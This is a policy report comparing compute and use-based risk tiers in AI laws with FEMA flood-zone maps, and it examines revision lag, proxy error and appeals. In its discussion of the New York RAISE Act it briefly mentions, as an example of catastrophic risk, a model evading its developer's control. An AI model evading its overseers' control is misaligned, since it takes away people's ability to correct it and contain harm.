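# Fixed risk tiers in AI regulation and hazards that change over time

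## What is a fixed risk tier, and why compare it with a flood map?

A fixed risk tier is a legal category whose boundary stays the same until someone formally changes it. Several of the main AI laws depend on such tiers. Lawmakers decide which systems look hazardous, define a category that covers them, and attach duties to everything in it. The hazard then keeps changing as developers get more ability out of the same hardware and people find new uses for the resulting systems. Whether this will leave AI law badly out of date is an open question, and flood maps are one place to look for evidence. The United States government has been mapping flood hazards, which also change over time, since the 1970s, so there is a long record of what happened to the boundaries it drew.

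### Two kinds of line in AI law

AI laws sort systems mostly by what people use them for, or by how much computation went into making them. A high-risk use list is a legal list of purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, for which an AI system must meet stricter duties. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply to a model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and a little over three years to reach 10^26.

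The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives examples. Unacceptable risk covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High risk includes software that scores exams, sorts CVs or helps decide who gets a loan, as well as AI safety components in transport networks and robot-assisted surgery. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, and the Act sets no rules for minimal-risk systems. The Commission says most AI systems pose limited to no risk, so the stricter rules don't apply to most products.

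Those levels work for a product with one use, but less well for a model that can write code, answer legal questions and draft a fraudulent email. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on such general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal. Under the compute threshold in that chapter, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as a systemic-risk model, the class with the strictest duties, unless its developer can show that it does not belong there.

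Outside Europe the usual figure is ten times higher. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, the same figure that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used before the next administration rescinded it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York and Illinois have similar laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

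| Jurisdiction and law | Compute line | Revenue line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | General-purpose model rules apply since August 2, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year, for the fuller duties | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year, for the fuller duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
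| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year, for the fuller duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027; yearly audits from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, with two further conditions | None for this duty | In force since January 22, 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year |
| United States, Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | None | Issued in 2023, since rescinded |

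The three American state laws each set two thresholds, the second of which applies only to developers that pass the first. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a full plan for handling catastrophic risk, and only they face civil penalties for breaking the substantive duties. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial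 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines both thresholds in nearly the same words.

New York has already changed its definition of a large developer once, before the definition applied to anyone. The original RAISE Act used compute, and the March amendment replaced that with a $500 million revenue test to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

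In South Korea, a model must meet two criteria besides the compute threshold. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, says the model must also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of a broad impact on fundamental rights. The guide sets the threshold at compute "exceeding" 10^26, while *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), from the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, puts it at 10^26 "or more". This difference is unlikely to matter for any real training run. The government revised the implementing decree in July 2026, but the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern matters such as public procurement and support for startups, not compute.

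A fixed line can be moved, but only if somebody acts to move it. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions in the state's frontier AI law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The European Commission can change specified parts of the AI Act by delegated act, which needs no new law but which Parliament and Council can block. South Korea's list of high-impact uses ends with an entry that allows a presidential decree to add other areas, according to CSET's English translation of the statute, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

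Lawmakers could also use a capability threshold or an indexed threshold. A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in tests, regardless of the compute used to train it or the purpose it is marketed for. An indexed threshold moves by formula, for instance by staying at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. New York and Illinois already require large developers to define their own capability thresholds in their published plans, but whether a developer must write a plan still depends on compute and revenue.

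### How a flood insurance rate map works

The flood insurance rate map is the official US map that fixes flood zones for insurance and building rules. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issues one for each community. FEMA's *What Are Flood Maps?* describes the process. Engineers study how often an area floods, how high the water rises and how far it spreads. Engineers and cartographers then use the results to draw the boundary of the high-risk flood zone, officially the Special Flood Hazard Area, where the chance of a flood is at least 1 percent in any year.

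People often call the flood that defines this zone the "100-year flood", and many take the name to mean that a flood of that size comes once a century. FEMA considers "1-percent annual chance flood" the more accurate term. The yearly chance is the same whether the last such flood came ninety years ago or last spring, and over a long stay it adds up. A house at the edge of the zone has a 99 percent chance of escaping in any one year. Its chance of escaping for all thirty years of a typical mortgage is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, so the chance of at least one such flood is

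1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 0.26, or about 26 percent.

FEMA's *What are Flood Zones and Maps?* gives the same 26 percent, and FEMA's *What's Your Flood Risk?* rounds it to 1 in 4. Over a century, the chance rises to 63 percent.

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays at 1 percent for thirty years, which matters for the comparison with AI. Suppose a house just outside the zone has a 0.5 percent chance of flooding each year, or about 14 percent over a thirty-year mortgage. Then a builder upstream paves over fields that used to soak up rain, and the yearly chance doubles. The house now faces the same 26 percent chance as its neighbours inside the zone and meets the definition of high risk. But the legal duties depend on the map, which still places the house outside the zone.

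In a community that takes part in the National Flood Insurance Program, the federal scheme that the maps serve, an owner inside the zone with a federally backed mortgage must buy flood insurance. The maps also guide local building codes and land-use decisions, as Jeremy Porter, who studies flood-risk mapping, explains in *FEMA's Flood Maps Often Miss Dangerous Flash Flood Risks, Leaving Homeowners Unprepared* (2025), an article republished by Naked Capitalism. Michael Grimm of FEMA told Congress that the map is the most used regulatory tool for helping communities manage flood risk. The map is useful partly because it is fixed. A lender, a buyer and a building inspector can all look up the same address and get the same answer, much as an AI developer can work out before a training run whether it will pass 10^26 FLOP.

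### Proxies, errors and lag

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. AI thresholds are fairly indirect proxies, as the New York act shows. The act defines catastrophic risk by outcome: a model materially contributes to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. The definition doesn't mention compute, but the act uses compute to decide which models it covers, on the theory that models with more training can do more. That theory weakens as algorithms become more efficient and the same amount of training compute produces more capability. A flood zone is a more direct measure of its hazard, since FEMA's engineers at least try to estimate the chance of a flood. It becomes a proxy as it ages,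 when an estimate of past conditions stands in for present ones.

Any proxy can err in two directions. One is under-inclusion, which leaves a real hazard outside the line. In flood mapping, the familiar evidence of under-inclusion is that more than 20 percent of claims under the federal insurance program come from outside the high-risk zone. This figure appears in *Understanding Your Risk*, an official page archived in 2016, and in PropertyCasualty360's *Fresh thinking about flood risk will close gaps, strengthen preparedness* (2025). It is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect map would leave some claims outside the zone, where there is far more land and the risk is lower but not zero. In the PropertyCasualty360 article, Porter reports a more direct measure, a 2023 assessment that found more than twice as many properties at risk of a 100-year flood as FEMA's maps identify.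 That assessment used a model built by First Street, the climate-risk organization where Porter works, and the count would differ with another model.

Distillation is a likely source of under-inclusion in AI regulation. In distillation, a developer trains one model to reproduce what another, usually larger, model does. An earlier RAISE bill in the New York State Senate counted certain distilled models as frontier models. The amended act has no such clause, so a distilled model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations appears to fall outside the act, even if it keeps much of what made the larger model dangerous.

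Over-inclusion is the error of keeping something inside the line when it is not, or is no longer, hazardous. For example, the owner of a house on a natural rise in a mapped flood zone has to pay for flood insurance even though water is unlikely to reach the house. A fixed compute threshold may produce the same error as more models cross it. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Many of those 200 will be ordinary by the standards of 2030, but it is less clear that they will be harmless, since a model does not become safe because a stronger one exists. In any case, the revenue threshold will spare small companies the heaviest duties.

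Revision lag is the time between a change in the hazard and the date on which a revised line takes legal effect. For example, when the AI Act was published in July 2024, it banned eight practices but did not ban apps that turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, which were already in circulation. Parliament and Council adopted an amendment in May 2026 that made these "nudification" apps the ninth banned practice, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. Counting only from the Act's publication, the lag was nearly two years and five months, including about six months after the legislators voted.

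### What the comparison predicts

Legal scholars have long treated AI law as a form of risk regulation. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, describes how the United States and the European Union are converging on that approach and sets out to identify its shortcomings. This literature does not seem to include an established, sustained comparison between AI tiers and flood maps, so it is best to treat the comparison as a hypothesis and see where it fails. It might fail because a flood map affects very large numbers of households, while a compute threshold affects a few companies with lawyers. It might also fail because a developer can plan a training run to finish just under a limit, whereas rivers do not respond to where FEMA draws its boundary. If the comparison still holds, three things should follow.

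Lawmakers and agencies will be late to revise the lines they draw. GAO's *FEMA Flood Maps* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that FEMA was producing more maps but still had trouble making them reflect current and future hazards. How much a delay matters depends on how fast the hazard changes. Two and a half years would be quick for revising a river valley's flood map, but several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time.

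Those who stand to lose from a revision will contest it. Gizmodo's *FEMA's Flood Maps Are Basically Lies* reports Porter's argument that many politicians have little interest in updating flood maps because new maps can bring higher insurance costs and limits on construction. As AI training runs grow, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models, so developers may themselves ask for it to be raised. They will probably resist a revision that would bring in smaller models that have become more capable. If the comparison holds, changes that add duties will be much harder to pass than changes that remove them.

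Some harm will fall outside the line. Some Illinois legislators have anticipated this. A separate bill in the state's General Assembly included a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Harm outside the line would prove little by itself, for the same reason that the 20 percent of flood claims does. Stronger evidence would be if the share of harm outside the line grew as the line got older.

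## How far do flood maps fall behind the hazard?

A flood map can be wrong because the hazard has changed since FEMA drew it. Erosion, sinking land, a rising sea or a wetter climate may have changed where the water goes, or builders may have paved over ground that used to absorb it. But many maps are wrong for other reasons. The engineers may have had poor elevation data or a crude model, so the flood zone boundary was wrong from the day the map took effect. FEMA's maps also generally leave out flooding caused by rain that falls faster than soil can absorb it or storm drains can carry it away. FEMA has never mapped many rural places.

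These errors need different remedies. More frequent revision helps when the hazard changes, but FEMA could redraw a river's flood zone every year and still miss a street that floods from rain. AI law could fail in both ways. A compute threshold can become a less reliable measure of risk as training methods improve, and a list of high-risk uses can omit a use that nobody had thought of.

Published figures rarely show how much of the error each cause accounts for. Wilson and Kousky (2019) report in *The Long Road to Adoption* that 4 to 10 percent of the nation's flood maps stop being current each year, but that rate combines new building with improvements in data and models. To measure only the change in the hazard, researchers would have to run the same flood model twice for one place, first with the land, buildings and climate as they were when FEMA made the map and then with today's. Comparing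 FEMA's map with another organization's model can't isolate that change, because the two differ in method as well as date. The closest official record is FEMA's check of its own engineering studies, in which reviewers look for changes in terrain, water flow and land development.

### From project planning to a map with legal force

FEMA must review each community's maps every five years and then decide whether to update them, according to its *Notice to Congress* (2025). Wilson and Kousky describe this as a duty to update the maps, but the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, reads the 1994 law as a duty to assess whether they need updating. On that reading, an old map does not in itself breach the law, and a review that finds a map out of date does not bring funding for a new one. Even a major flood does not by itself make FEMA model a community's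 risk again.

A revision begins with five to seven months of planning, in which a contractor and local officials work out what needs study. Engineers then spend 11 to 21 months gathering data on rainfall, rivers and land use, building models and producing a preliminary map. Adoption by the community takes another 9 to 15 months. These estimates come from the Technical Mapping Advisory Council, which Congress created to advise FEMA on its maps. The official ideal for the whole process is 25 months, which a project can meet only if every stage takes the shortest estimated time. The longest estimates add up to 43 months.

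Actual projects often take longer than that. The council says a typical revision takes three to five years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025) says it can often take six and a half years or longer. FEMA now gives a timeframe of "at least 18 months" and has about 1,000 projects under way, according to ABC13 Houston's *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners, leaving millions without insurance* (2026).

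The preliminary map has no legal force. FEMA presents it at public meetings and opens a 90-day period in which communities and owners can appeal. After resolving any objections, FEMA sends the community a Letter of Final Determination, and the map takes effect six months later. The community must update its building rules to comply within those six months or lose its place in the insurance program.

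One map for Plymouth County, Massachusetts, went through these steps fairly quickly. FEMA issued the preliminary version on May 23, 2014, opened the appeal period on August 7, and sent the final letter on January 16, 2015. The map took effect on July 16, 2015, about 14 months after the preliminary version. During those months FEMA had newer information about the county's flood risk, but lenders still had to use the old map.

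### What the notices to Congress show

Laws passed in 2012 and 2014 require FEMA to tell members of Congress when maps in their areas are about to change. Wilson and Kousky used these notices to measure how long adoption takes. They collected 2,097 official actions from June 2014 to 2017, matched those about the same map and counted the days between them. They could follow the process from the preliminary map to the end in 181 jurisdictions.

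Adoption took 531 days on average, and a quarter of cases took more than 659. FEMA's guidance gives a total of 210 to 420 days for the two phases that every map goes through.

| Phase | FEMA's advised duration | Average observed | A quarter took longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary map to start of appeals | 90–150 days | 291 days | 405 days |
| Start of appeals to final letter or revised map | 120–270 days | 296 days | 378 days |
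| Revised map to final letter, where FEMA issued one | None given | 228 days | 302 days |

The first phase overran the most, and it ends before anyone can file a formal appeal. So formal appeals can't explain the whole delay, although local officials may well raise objections before the appeal period opens.

Wilson and Kousky define the phases as ending with the final letter, which leaves out the six months before a map takes effect. Adding those months, and the 16 to 28 months that the advisory council allows for planning and modelling, gives a total of roughly three and a quarter to four and a quarter years, within the council's own range of three to five years.

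The true average is probably higher still. Wilson and Kousky left out 366 unfinished processes, as well as those that began before their study period. Because that period was three years long, their sample excludes any process that took longer. The extreme case they single out, again from Plymouth County but presumably for a different map, took 1,028 days, close to the longest the method could have recorded.

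The notices also record changes between the preliminary and final maps. Of the 332 jurisdictions that completed an appeal period, 96 (29 percent) won a revised map. The data don't show which of the other 236 appealed and failed and which never appealed. Income per person averaged about $29,900 in the places that won revisions, compared with $27,500 across all 332. Inland communities with revisions had $2,184 more income per person than inland communities without them, while on the coast the gap was $285. Neither difference appears to be statistically significant.

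When Wilson and Kousky controlled for other factors, income no longer predicted a revision. Coastal location, the share of adults with a college education and the size of past flood claims still did, and coastal location raised the odds by a factor of about 2.3. A technical appeal requires expensive evidence within 90 days, which may favour places with money and expertise, but coasts are also harder to map and their risk may change faster.

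Wilson and Kousky suggest data collection, technical problems and community opposition as possible causes of the delays, but their evidence doesn't establish the causes. Their statistical models explain only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in the length of the first two phases. The results on race are inconsistent. Counties with fewer non-white residents had slightly longer preliminary phases in the simple correlations, but shorter ones once the model included controls. Some of the delay may be useful if FEMA spends the time correcting mistakes.

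### How many maps are out of date

The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's 2017 audit, *FEMA Needs to Improve Management of Its Flood Mapping Programs*, measures the share of mapped river and coast miles that are current. A mile is current if its engineering study is new or updated, or if it has passed FEMA's check in the past five years. In 2009, FEMA set a goal of having 80 percent of its mapped miles current by the end of fiscal year 2014. It cut the goal to 64 percent in February 2014 but reached 49 percent. By December 2016, the share had fallen to 42 percent.

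The other 58 percent of miles include some that failed the check and need a new study and some that nobody had checked within five years, so some of their maps may still be accurate. The fall from 49 to 42 percent could therefore mean that FEMA's reviewers had fallen behind while many of the rivers changed little.

Much of the delay was administrative. FEMA blamed the drop on a funding shortfall, since it had expected $1.47 billion for mapping between 2010 and 2014 and received $1.23 billion. But the auditors also found $194 million unspent, which officials attributed to long-running or unclosed projects. About one in eight active mapping projects was on hold. Of the 88 stalled river projects the auditors examined, 65 had been on hold for more than a year. New levee guidance had held up 28 of them, for an average of 2.9 years, and another 21 had stopped because the mapping contract had run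 out.

FEMA later reached its 80 percent goal, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *Flood Risk Mapping Priorities*, and then made staying at 80 percent one of its priorities. So even a program this slow can avoid a large backlog, but doing so takes constant work. If 4 to 10 percent of maps lapse each year, 12 to 50 percent lapse during a revision that takes three to five years, before subtracting those that FEMA renews in the meantime.

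Some maps can also be very old even when a high share of miles is current. The Congressional Research Service reports that most communities have maps from the past 15 to 20 years, though some rural maps may date from the 1980s. The studies behind a map are older than the date on it, so a map can look newer than it is. Key West, Florida, relies on flood studies more than 30 years old, according to NOTUS's *New Flood Maps Could Prevent Deadly Disasters. Politics Pose a Roadblock*.

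The measure also covers only what FEMA has chosen to map, which as of 2025 was about 1.3 million miles of rivers and coast. FEMA maps the most populated places first. It says 95 percent of the population lives in mapped areas, but about two-thirds of the country's streams, rivers and coastlines remain unmapped, according to *No maps, no insurance* (Webber and Wildeman, 2026), an Associated Press report. The floodplain managers' association estimates that mapping the rest would cost $4 billion to $12 billion. FEMA has never had that much for mapping, and it lost close to 20 percent of its workforce in 2025.

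### How much risk lies outside the zones

Independent researchers have tried to estimate what the maps miss. Wilson and Kousky cite a 2018 study by Wing and colleagues, which estimated that nearly 41 million Americans were exposed to a flood with a 1 percent annual chance, compared with 13 million on FEMA's maps. First Street has published several counts of properties, including a 2020 figure cited in Yu's *Not in a FEMA Flood Zone?* (2026) and a later one reported by Insurance Journal (2023). In October 2026, GAO used First Street's data for its own estimate in *Flood Insurance*.

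| Estimate | What it counts | Result | Comparison with FEMA's zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing and colleagues, 2018 | People | Nearly 41 million | About three times as many |
| First Street, 2020 | Properties | 14.6 million | About 6 million more |
| First Street, 2023 | Properties | 17.7 million | More than twice as many |
| GAO with First Street data, 2026 | High-risk properties outside the zones | About 13 million | Not applicable |

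These estimates all exceed FEMA's count, but they agree less than they seem to. The ratio runs from about 1.7 in First Street's 2020 estimate to more than 3 in Wing's. Some of that gap arises because First Street counts properties and Wing counts people, and a block of flats may be one property with a hundred residents. Some of it probably comes from differences between the models. GAO's figure does not independently support First Street's, because it uses the same data. Even models that produce the same national total could disagree about which houses are at risk.

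First Street's count rose by more than 3 million in three years. The climate and the built environment hardly changed enough in that time to put a fifth more properties at risk. In its 2023 report, First Street concentrated on rainfall and argued that federal agencies were using outdated rainfall data, so better data and modelling probably account for most of the increase. Much of the gap with FEMA's count also comes from differences in modelling, because First Street includes heavy rain and small streams that FEMA does not map. First Street's chief economist, Jeremy Porter, told the Associated Press that the federal maps are missing "a whole source of flooding."

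FEMA's flood maps generally left out heavy rain from the beginning, and the omission matters more each year because a warming climate makes heavy rain worse. In a 2021 audit, GAO criticized FEMA for leaving out heavy rainfall and the best available climate science, and warned that many of the fixes could take years. Five years later, GAO was asking Congress to require FEMA to consider heavy rain when deciding who must buy insurance.

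In 2023 the advisory council wrote that the current method "underestimates the 1% annual chance flood 50% of the time", as Undark (2025) reports. Any best estimate whose errors are equally likely to fall on either side will be too low about half the time, so the statistic shows that the flood zone's boundary is uncertain, not that FEMA consistently draws the zone too small. The underestimates still matter if they do more damage than overestimates, and the council recommended two new zones, both larger than the present one.

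Insurance claims offer a rough check that doesn't depend on another model. According to GAO's 2021 audit, a FEMA official reported that over 40 percent of claims from 2017 to 2019 came from areas that were unmapped or outside the zones. That is about double the usual figure, which could be a sign of drift.

A few large storms more likely explain the jump. The Hill's *In aftermath of hurricanes, FEMA's slow flood mapping leaves homeowners vulnerable* reports that when Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, researchers at the University of California, Davis, estimated that more than half of the flooding in Harris County lay outside any mapped flood zone. A flood larger than the 1 percent flood will spread beyond even a perfect 1 percent line. To use claims to measure how far maps have fallen behind the hazard, researchers would need to compare old and new maps in floods of similar size.

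### North Carolina in 2024 and Michigan in 2026

On September 27, 2024, Hurricane Helene raised the Swannanoa River in western North Carolina to historic levels. Liz Barker's house, near the river outside Asheville, was not in the high-risk zone, but the water reached its attic. Barker told ABC News that the flood filled 24 homes on her street up to the gutters and that only one of those households had flood insurance. In the surrounding county, fewer than 1 percent of homes had a federal flood policy.

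The map for Barker's area dated from January 2010, with minor revisions since, and was more than 14 years old when Helene hit. The case doesn't establish that the map's age was to blame, because Helene's rain fell on ground that another storm had soaked days before, and a newer map of the 1 percent flood might still have left Barker's street outside the zone. The case is better evidence of how much the zone boundary affects decisions about insurance. Barker looked into insurance after a tropical storm flooded the street and yard in 2021, but it was expensive, the risk seemed low, and no lender required it.

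In Michigan, missing maps were part of the problem. Record rain in April 2026 fell on top of record March snow, and floods led to a state of emergency in dozens of counties. Black Lake, where floating ice broke through windows, lies partly in Cheboygan County, which has a FEMA map from 2012, and partly in Presque Isle County, most of which FEMA has never mapped. Both shores carry some flood risk, but only the Cheboygan shore had a map that could show it.

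The Michigan flood also exceeded the 100-year level in many places, according to the state's flood insurance coordinator, so even a complete set of current maps would have left some of the flooded homes outside the zone. Richard Rood, a climate scientist at the University of Michigan, thinks such a storm is better considered "typical of the climate of the future." If that is right, the 1 percent flood is getting bigger, and the zones that engineers draw from past rainfall will be too small even where their work was sound. That would be a moving hazard in the strict sense, but one flood isn't enough to establish it.

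### Why people read "outside the zone" as "safe"

A house just outside the line on a flood map may have a 0.9 percent chance of flooding each year, which few people would call safe. FEMA says its maps are not predictions of where it will flood. Yet many owners treat the line as a yes-or-no answer, according to Susan Crawford, a former Harvard law professor who writes about climate. She told ABC News that people inside the line believe they face a risk and should buy insurance, while people outside it believe they don't need to.

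Others besides owners make this mistake. Diane Peterman, who lives on Black Lake, tried three times to buy flood insurance and was told, "You're not in a flood zone." Her township belongs to the federal program, so insurance should have been available, and a neighbour had a policy. FEMA's National Risk Index, which gives each community a single score for natural disasters, contains a similar error. According to Chad Berginnis of the floodplain managers' association, it assumes that a community without a floodplain map has no flood risk. A community that FEMA has not studied can therefore look safer than one it has.

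Even a perfectly placed flood zone boundary would not show how risk varies within the zone. Yu, who studies how floods affect homes, points out that the map does not show how deep the water is likely to be at a particular house. Two houses in the same zone and on the same street can face very different damage if one is newer and the other sits at the low end of the road.

Other beliefs keep people from buying insurance. GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It*, a summary of its October 2026 report, notes that many owners think an ordinary homeowner's policy covers floods, which it usually does not. Others count on federal disaster aid, which averaged $3,500 per homeowner over the past decade, compared with an average flood insurance payment of $88,700.

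Still, the legal boundary of the high-risk zone makes a large difference to insurance coverage. GAO estimates that 43 percent of properties inside the zone have flood insurance, compared with 2 percent outside it, and considers the purchase requirement the main reason people buy. Of all high-risk properties, whether inside or outside the zone, 86 percent had no federal flood policy in April 2026.

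GAO counts 13 million high-risk properties outside the zones. If FEMA redrew the zones to include all of them, and their owners bought flood insurance at the same 43 percent rate, roughly 5.6 million would be insured, but more than 7 million still would not. At the 2 percent rate, the number insured is about 260,000, though that may be too low because the 2 percent figure also includes many properties with little risk.

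## Who moves the line when a flood map is redrawn?

Federal rules tie the duty to buy flood insurance to the high-risk zone, so moving the zone's boundary changes who has to buy it. FEMA draws the boundary, and owners and local governments can ask for changes before and after the map takes effect. They nearly always want a smaller zone.

People can foresee the costs of a larger flood zone. After FEMA's 2015 preliminary map put Paul Doyle's house in Rockaway Park, Queens, in the high-risk zone, Doyle spoke of insurance bills of $15,000 to $20,000, according to CBS New York's *FEMA Agrees To Revise New York City Flood Maps*. Doyle also said the house had flooded only once in 30 years. That record doesn't count against the zone, because a house with a 1 percent yearly chance of flooding will most likely go 30 years without a flood. In Clinton, Montana, a farm owner named Patterson stands to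 lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in property value if a new map goes through, KPAX reports.

Towns have economic reasons to object to new flood maps. South Beloit, Illinois, spent five or six years getting an old hotel torn down, and a council member told NOTUS that nobody would now act on the site until FEMA clarified its plans for the new map. US Senator Daines of Montana objected in *Daines Expresses Concern Over Proposed Flood Maps for Choteau* that a new map would hold back the town's economy while work to reduce the flood risk was already under way.

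The benefits are harder to see. In any one year, 99 out of 100 owners at the edge of the zone pay for insurance and have no flood. Much of the benefit goes to people who don't yet know they will need the protection, such as whoever later buys a house that a builder raised to meet the code.

### Pralle's argument about insurance

Pralle (2018) argues in *Drawing lines* that using flood maps to run an insurance program shifts the debate from hazard to cost. A new map determines who must buy insurance, so elected officials judge it by how many of their constituents will have to pay. They then push for the smallest zone they can get, and the town spends little time discussing what a flood would do.

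Pralle, a political scientist at Syracuse University, interviewed ten people, mostly flood officials and city staff, and attended public meetings in Syracuse, New York. Bill Nechamen, who used to run New York State's floodplain section, told Pralle about the village of Canajoharie, where a 2006 flood damaged a factory that was the largest employer and taxpayer. The factory moved away, which also harmed people whose houses were nowhere near the flood zone. A debate about premiums would have left out that harm. Larry Larson of the Association of State Floodplain Managers had heard of local leaders who used appeals to gain a few more years of building under the old map.

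The interviews are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how often it succeeds. Pralle's interviewees also described towns that used new maps to rethink where they built. Pralle blames insurance only in part, because FEMA has also lacked money and good local climate data.

The causes are hard to separate in Syracuse. The city's old maps dated from the 1980s, and gauges on Onondaga Creek showed flows about 25 percent higher than earlier studies had found. FEMA issued a preliminary map in 2008. The city hired an engineering firm in 2010, won minor changes and then asked its members of Congress for help. FEMA stopped work because "the political scrutiny was so high", one of its officials said. The city hired a second firm and persuaded New York State and the Army Corps of Engineers to dredge the creek. By the time FEMA sent its final letter in May 2016, the zone near the creek on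 the city's south side had shrunk by about a third.

Some of that reduction was presumably real, because a dredged creek can carry more water, and some may have come from better modelling. Political pressure gave the city time for both the dredging and the modelling. But many residents of the south side, a largely Black and low-income area, had taken no part in the negotiations. In early 2017 their banks sent letters telling them to buy flood insurance, and for some this was the first they had heard of a ten-year process. One activist called the map a "new form of redlining", after the old practice of denying mortgages in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

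### The routes for changing a zone

FEMA's *Community Members' Guide to Initiating Map Revisions* explains how to appeal a preliminary map and how to get a single building removed from the zone later. FEMA's *Letter of Map Revision (LOMR) vs. Appeal* (2021) covers larger changes that can't wait for a full new map. Several of these routes depend on the base flood elevation, the height water would reach in the 1 percent flood.

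| Route | Who can ask | When | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Communities and owners | During the 90-day period for a preliminary map | Technical evidence that a flood height or boundary is wrong |
| Scientific Resolution Panel | Communities | After an appeal and 60 days of consultation with FEMA | An unresolved dispute over the data |
| Letter of map amendment | Owners | After the map takes effect | The building or land is above the base flood elevation |
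| Letter of map revision based on fill | Owners | After the map takes effect | Someone has raised the land with earth |
| Letter of map revision | Communities, owners and businesses | Between full map updates | A physical change, or better technical data |

The panel has five members, none of whom may work for FEMA. The community and FEMA choose them together from a pool of experts kept by the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Scientific and Technical Experts Wanted* program. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the panel 90 days to decide and requires it to side with either FEMA or the community on each point. FEMA's administrator can reject the decision only if following it would leave out a substantial flood risk or break the law, and must then explain the rejection in writing within 60 days.

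The panel may use only data that the two sides have supplied, so it is a useful check on FEMA for a town with a good engineering study but little help to a town that couldn't afford one.

Whoever challenges the map normally pays for the evidence. In *Appeals and Comments*, FEMA asks appellants to show that better data or methods exist and to supply the alternative analysis. Pralle reports that an individual owner, business or developer may spend hundreds or thousands of dollars on surveyors or engineers. A town may need a full study of a river. An official recalls in minutes published by Montana's natural resources department (Montana DNRC, 2025) that a successful appeal in Gallatin County "wasn't an easy task" because of all the data it required.

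Mequon, Wisconsin, a city of about 25,000 people, has no certified flood modellers on its staff. Its mayor told NOTUS that the city was unable to challenge its new flood map during the appeal period. The map took effect in 2024, and the city has since hired a private firm to prepare a request to change it. The mayor says FEMA left out data from a government river gauge that would have shown a lower risk. If the mayor is right, residents are paying for insurance because of an error that the city couldn't challenge in time.

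Places with more money can hold up a map for years. A 2019 FEMA analysis of the Florida Keys found that more than 2,000 buildings in Key West faced a risk of serious flooding that the existing map did not show. Monroe County hired a large engineering firm and appealed in 2021, asking FEMA to take almost all of the city centre out of the flood zone. When NOTUS reported on the case in 2025, FEMA had not resolved the appeal, and the old map still applied.

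### How many buildings leave the zone

Lea and Pralle (2021), in *To Appeal and Amend*, measured how flood maps change after FEMA releases the preliminary version. For recently updated maps, they laid the preliminary and current flood zones over building outlines and counted how many buildings had moved in or out. More buildings left the high-risk zone than entered it, for a net reduction of more than 20,000.

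The starting point for counting changes matters because a new map can shrink a flood zone before anyone appeals. In Fairfax County, Virginia, FEMA expected its preliminary map to take about 995 structures out of the zone and bring 510 in, according to FFXnow's *New maps move Cub Run, Wolftrap Creek and more* (2022). Lea and Pralle's method excludes those changes and counts only the ones made after the preliminary map.

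Lea and Pralle also found that zones changed more often in places with higher home values, newer buildings and a larger white share of the population. This fits the idea that the cost of evidence affects who gets a zone changed, but it doesn't prove favouritism. Owners of newer buildings may have a better case, for instance because builders raised the land to meet modern rules. The count also includes changes in both directions, so it doesn't show that richer places won more removals.

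Leaving the flood zone can hurt owners, who save money if they drop their insurance but are then uncovered when a flood comes. Nelson Institute's *The New Gerrymander*, an essay by the flood scientist Beth Tellman, reports that FEMA's map changes from 2006 to 2019 removed a net 1.4 million properties from the zone. Tellman writes that this disproportionately affected Black and Hispanic communities and reduced insurance coverage there.

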